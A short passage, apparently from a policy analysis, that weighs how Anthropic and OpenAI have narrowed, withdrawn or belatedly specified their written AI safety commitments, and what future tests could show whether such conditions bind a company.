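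These cases involve only two companies and many other influences, so they can't show which form of wording holds best. They give more evidence about outcome standards than about the other three forms. Days before applying its security standard, Anthropic narrowed it by excluding more insiders. It also withdrew its general promise of acceptable risk before that promise forced a pause. OpenAI kept its standard but specified the details late. The measures Anthropic listed, such as classifiers and logs, have lasted better, but they have never required it to hold back a finished model. No company has yet had to stop for lack of a strong argument, since Anthropic recommends that standard without promising to meet it. Comparison with rivals mostly served as a reason for dropping a promise.

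If Anthropic's old policy had still applied on 10 November, the company would have had to choose between slowing down, rewriting its policy that week, and deciding that it hadn't met the threshold. Any of these choices would have been much better evidence about whether a written condition can bind a company. The next test may come from OpenAI. In August it could write the controls for a Critical model as it went along, because it had never specified them before. If it publishes them in its new framework, it will have to follow them for the next such model or change the text publicly.
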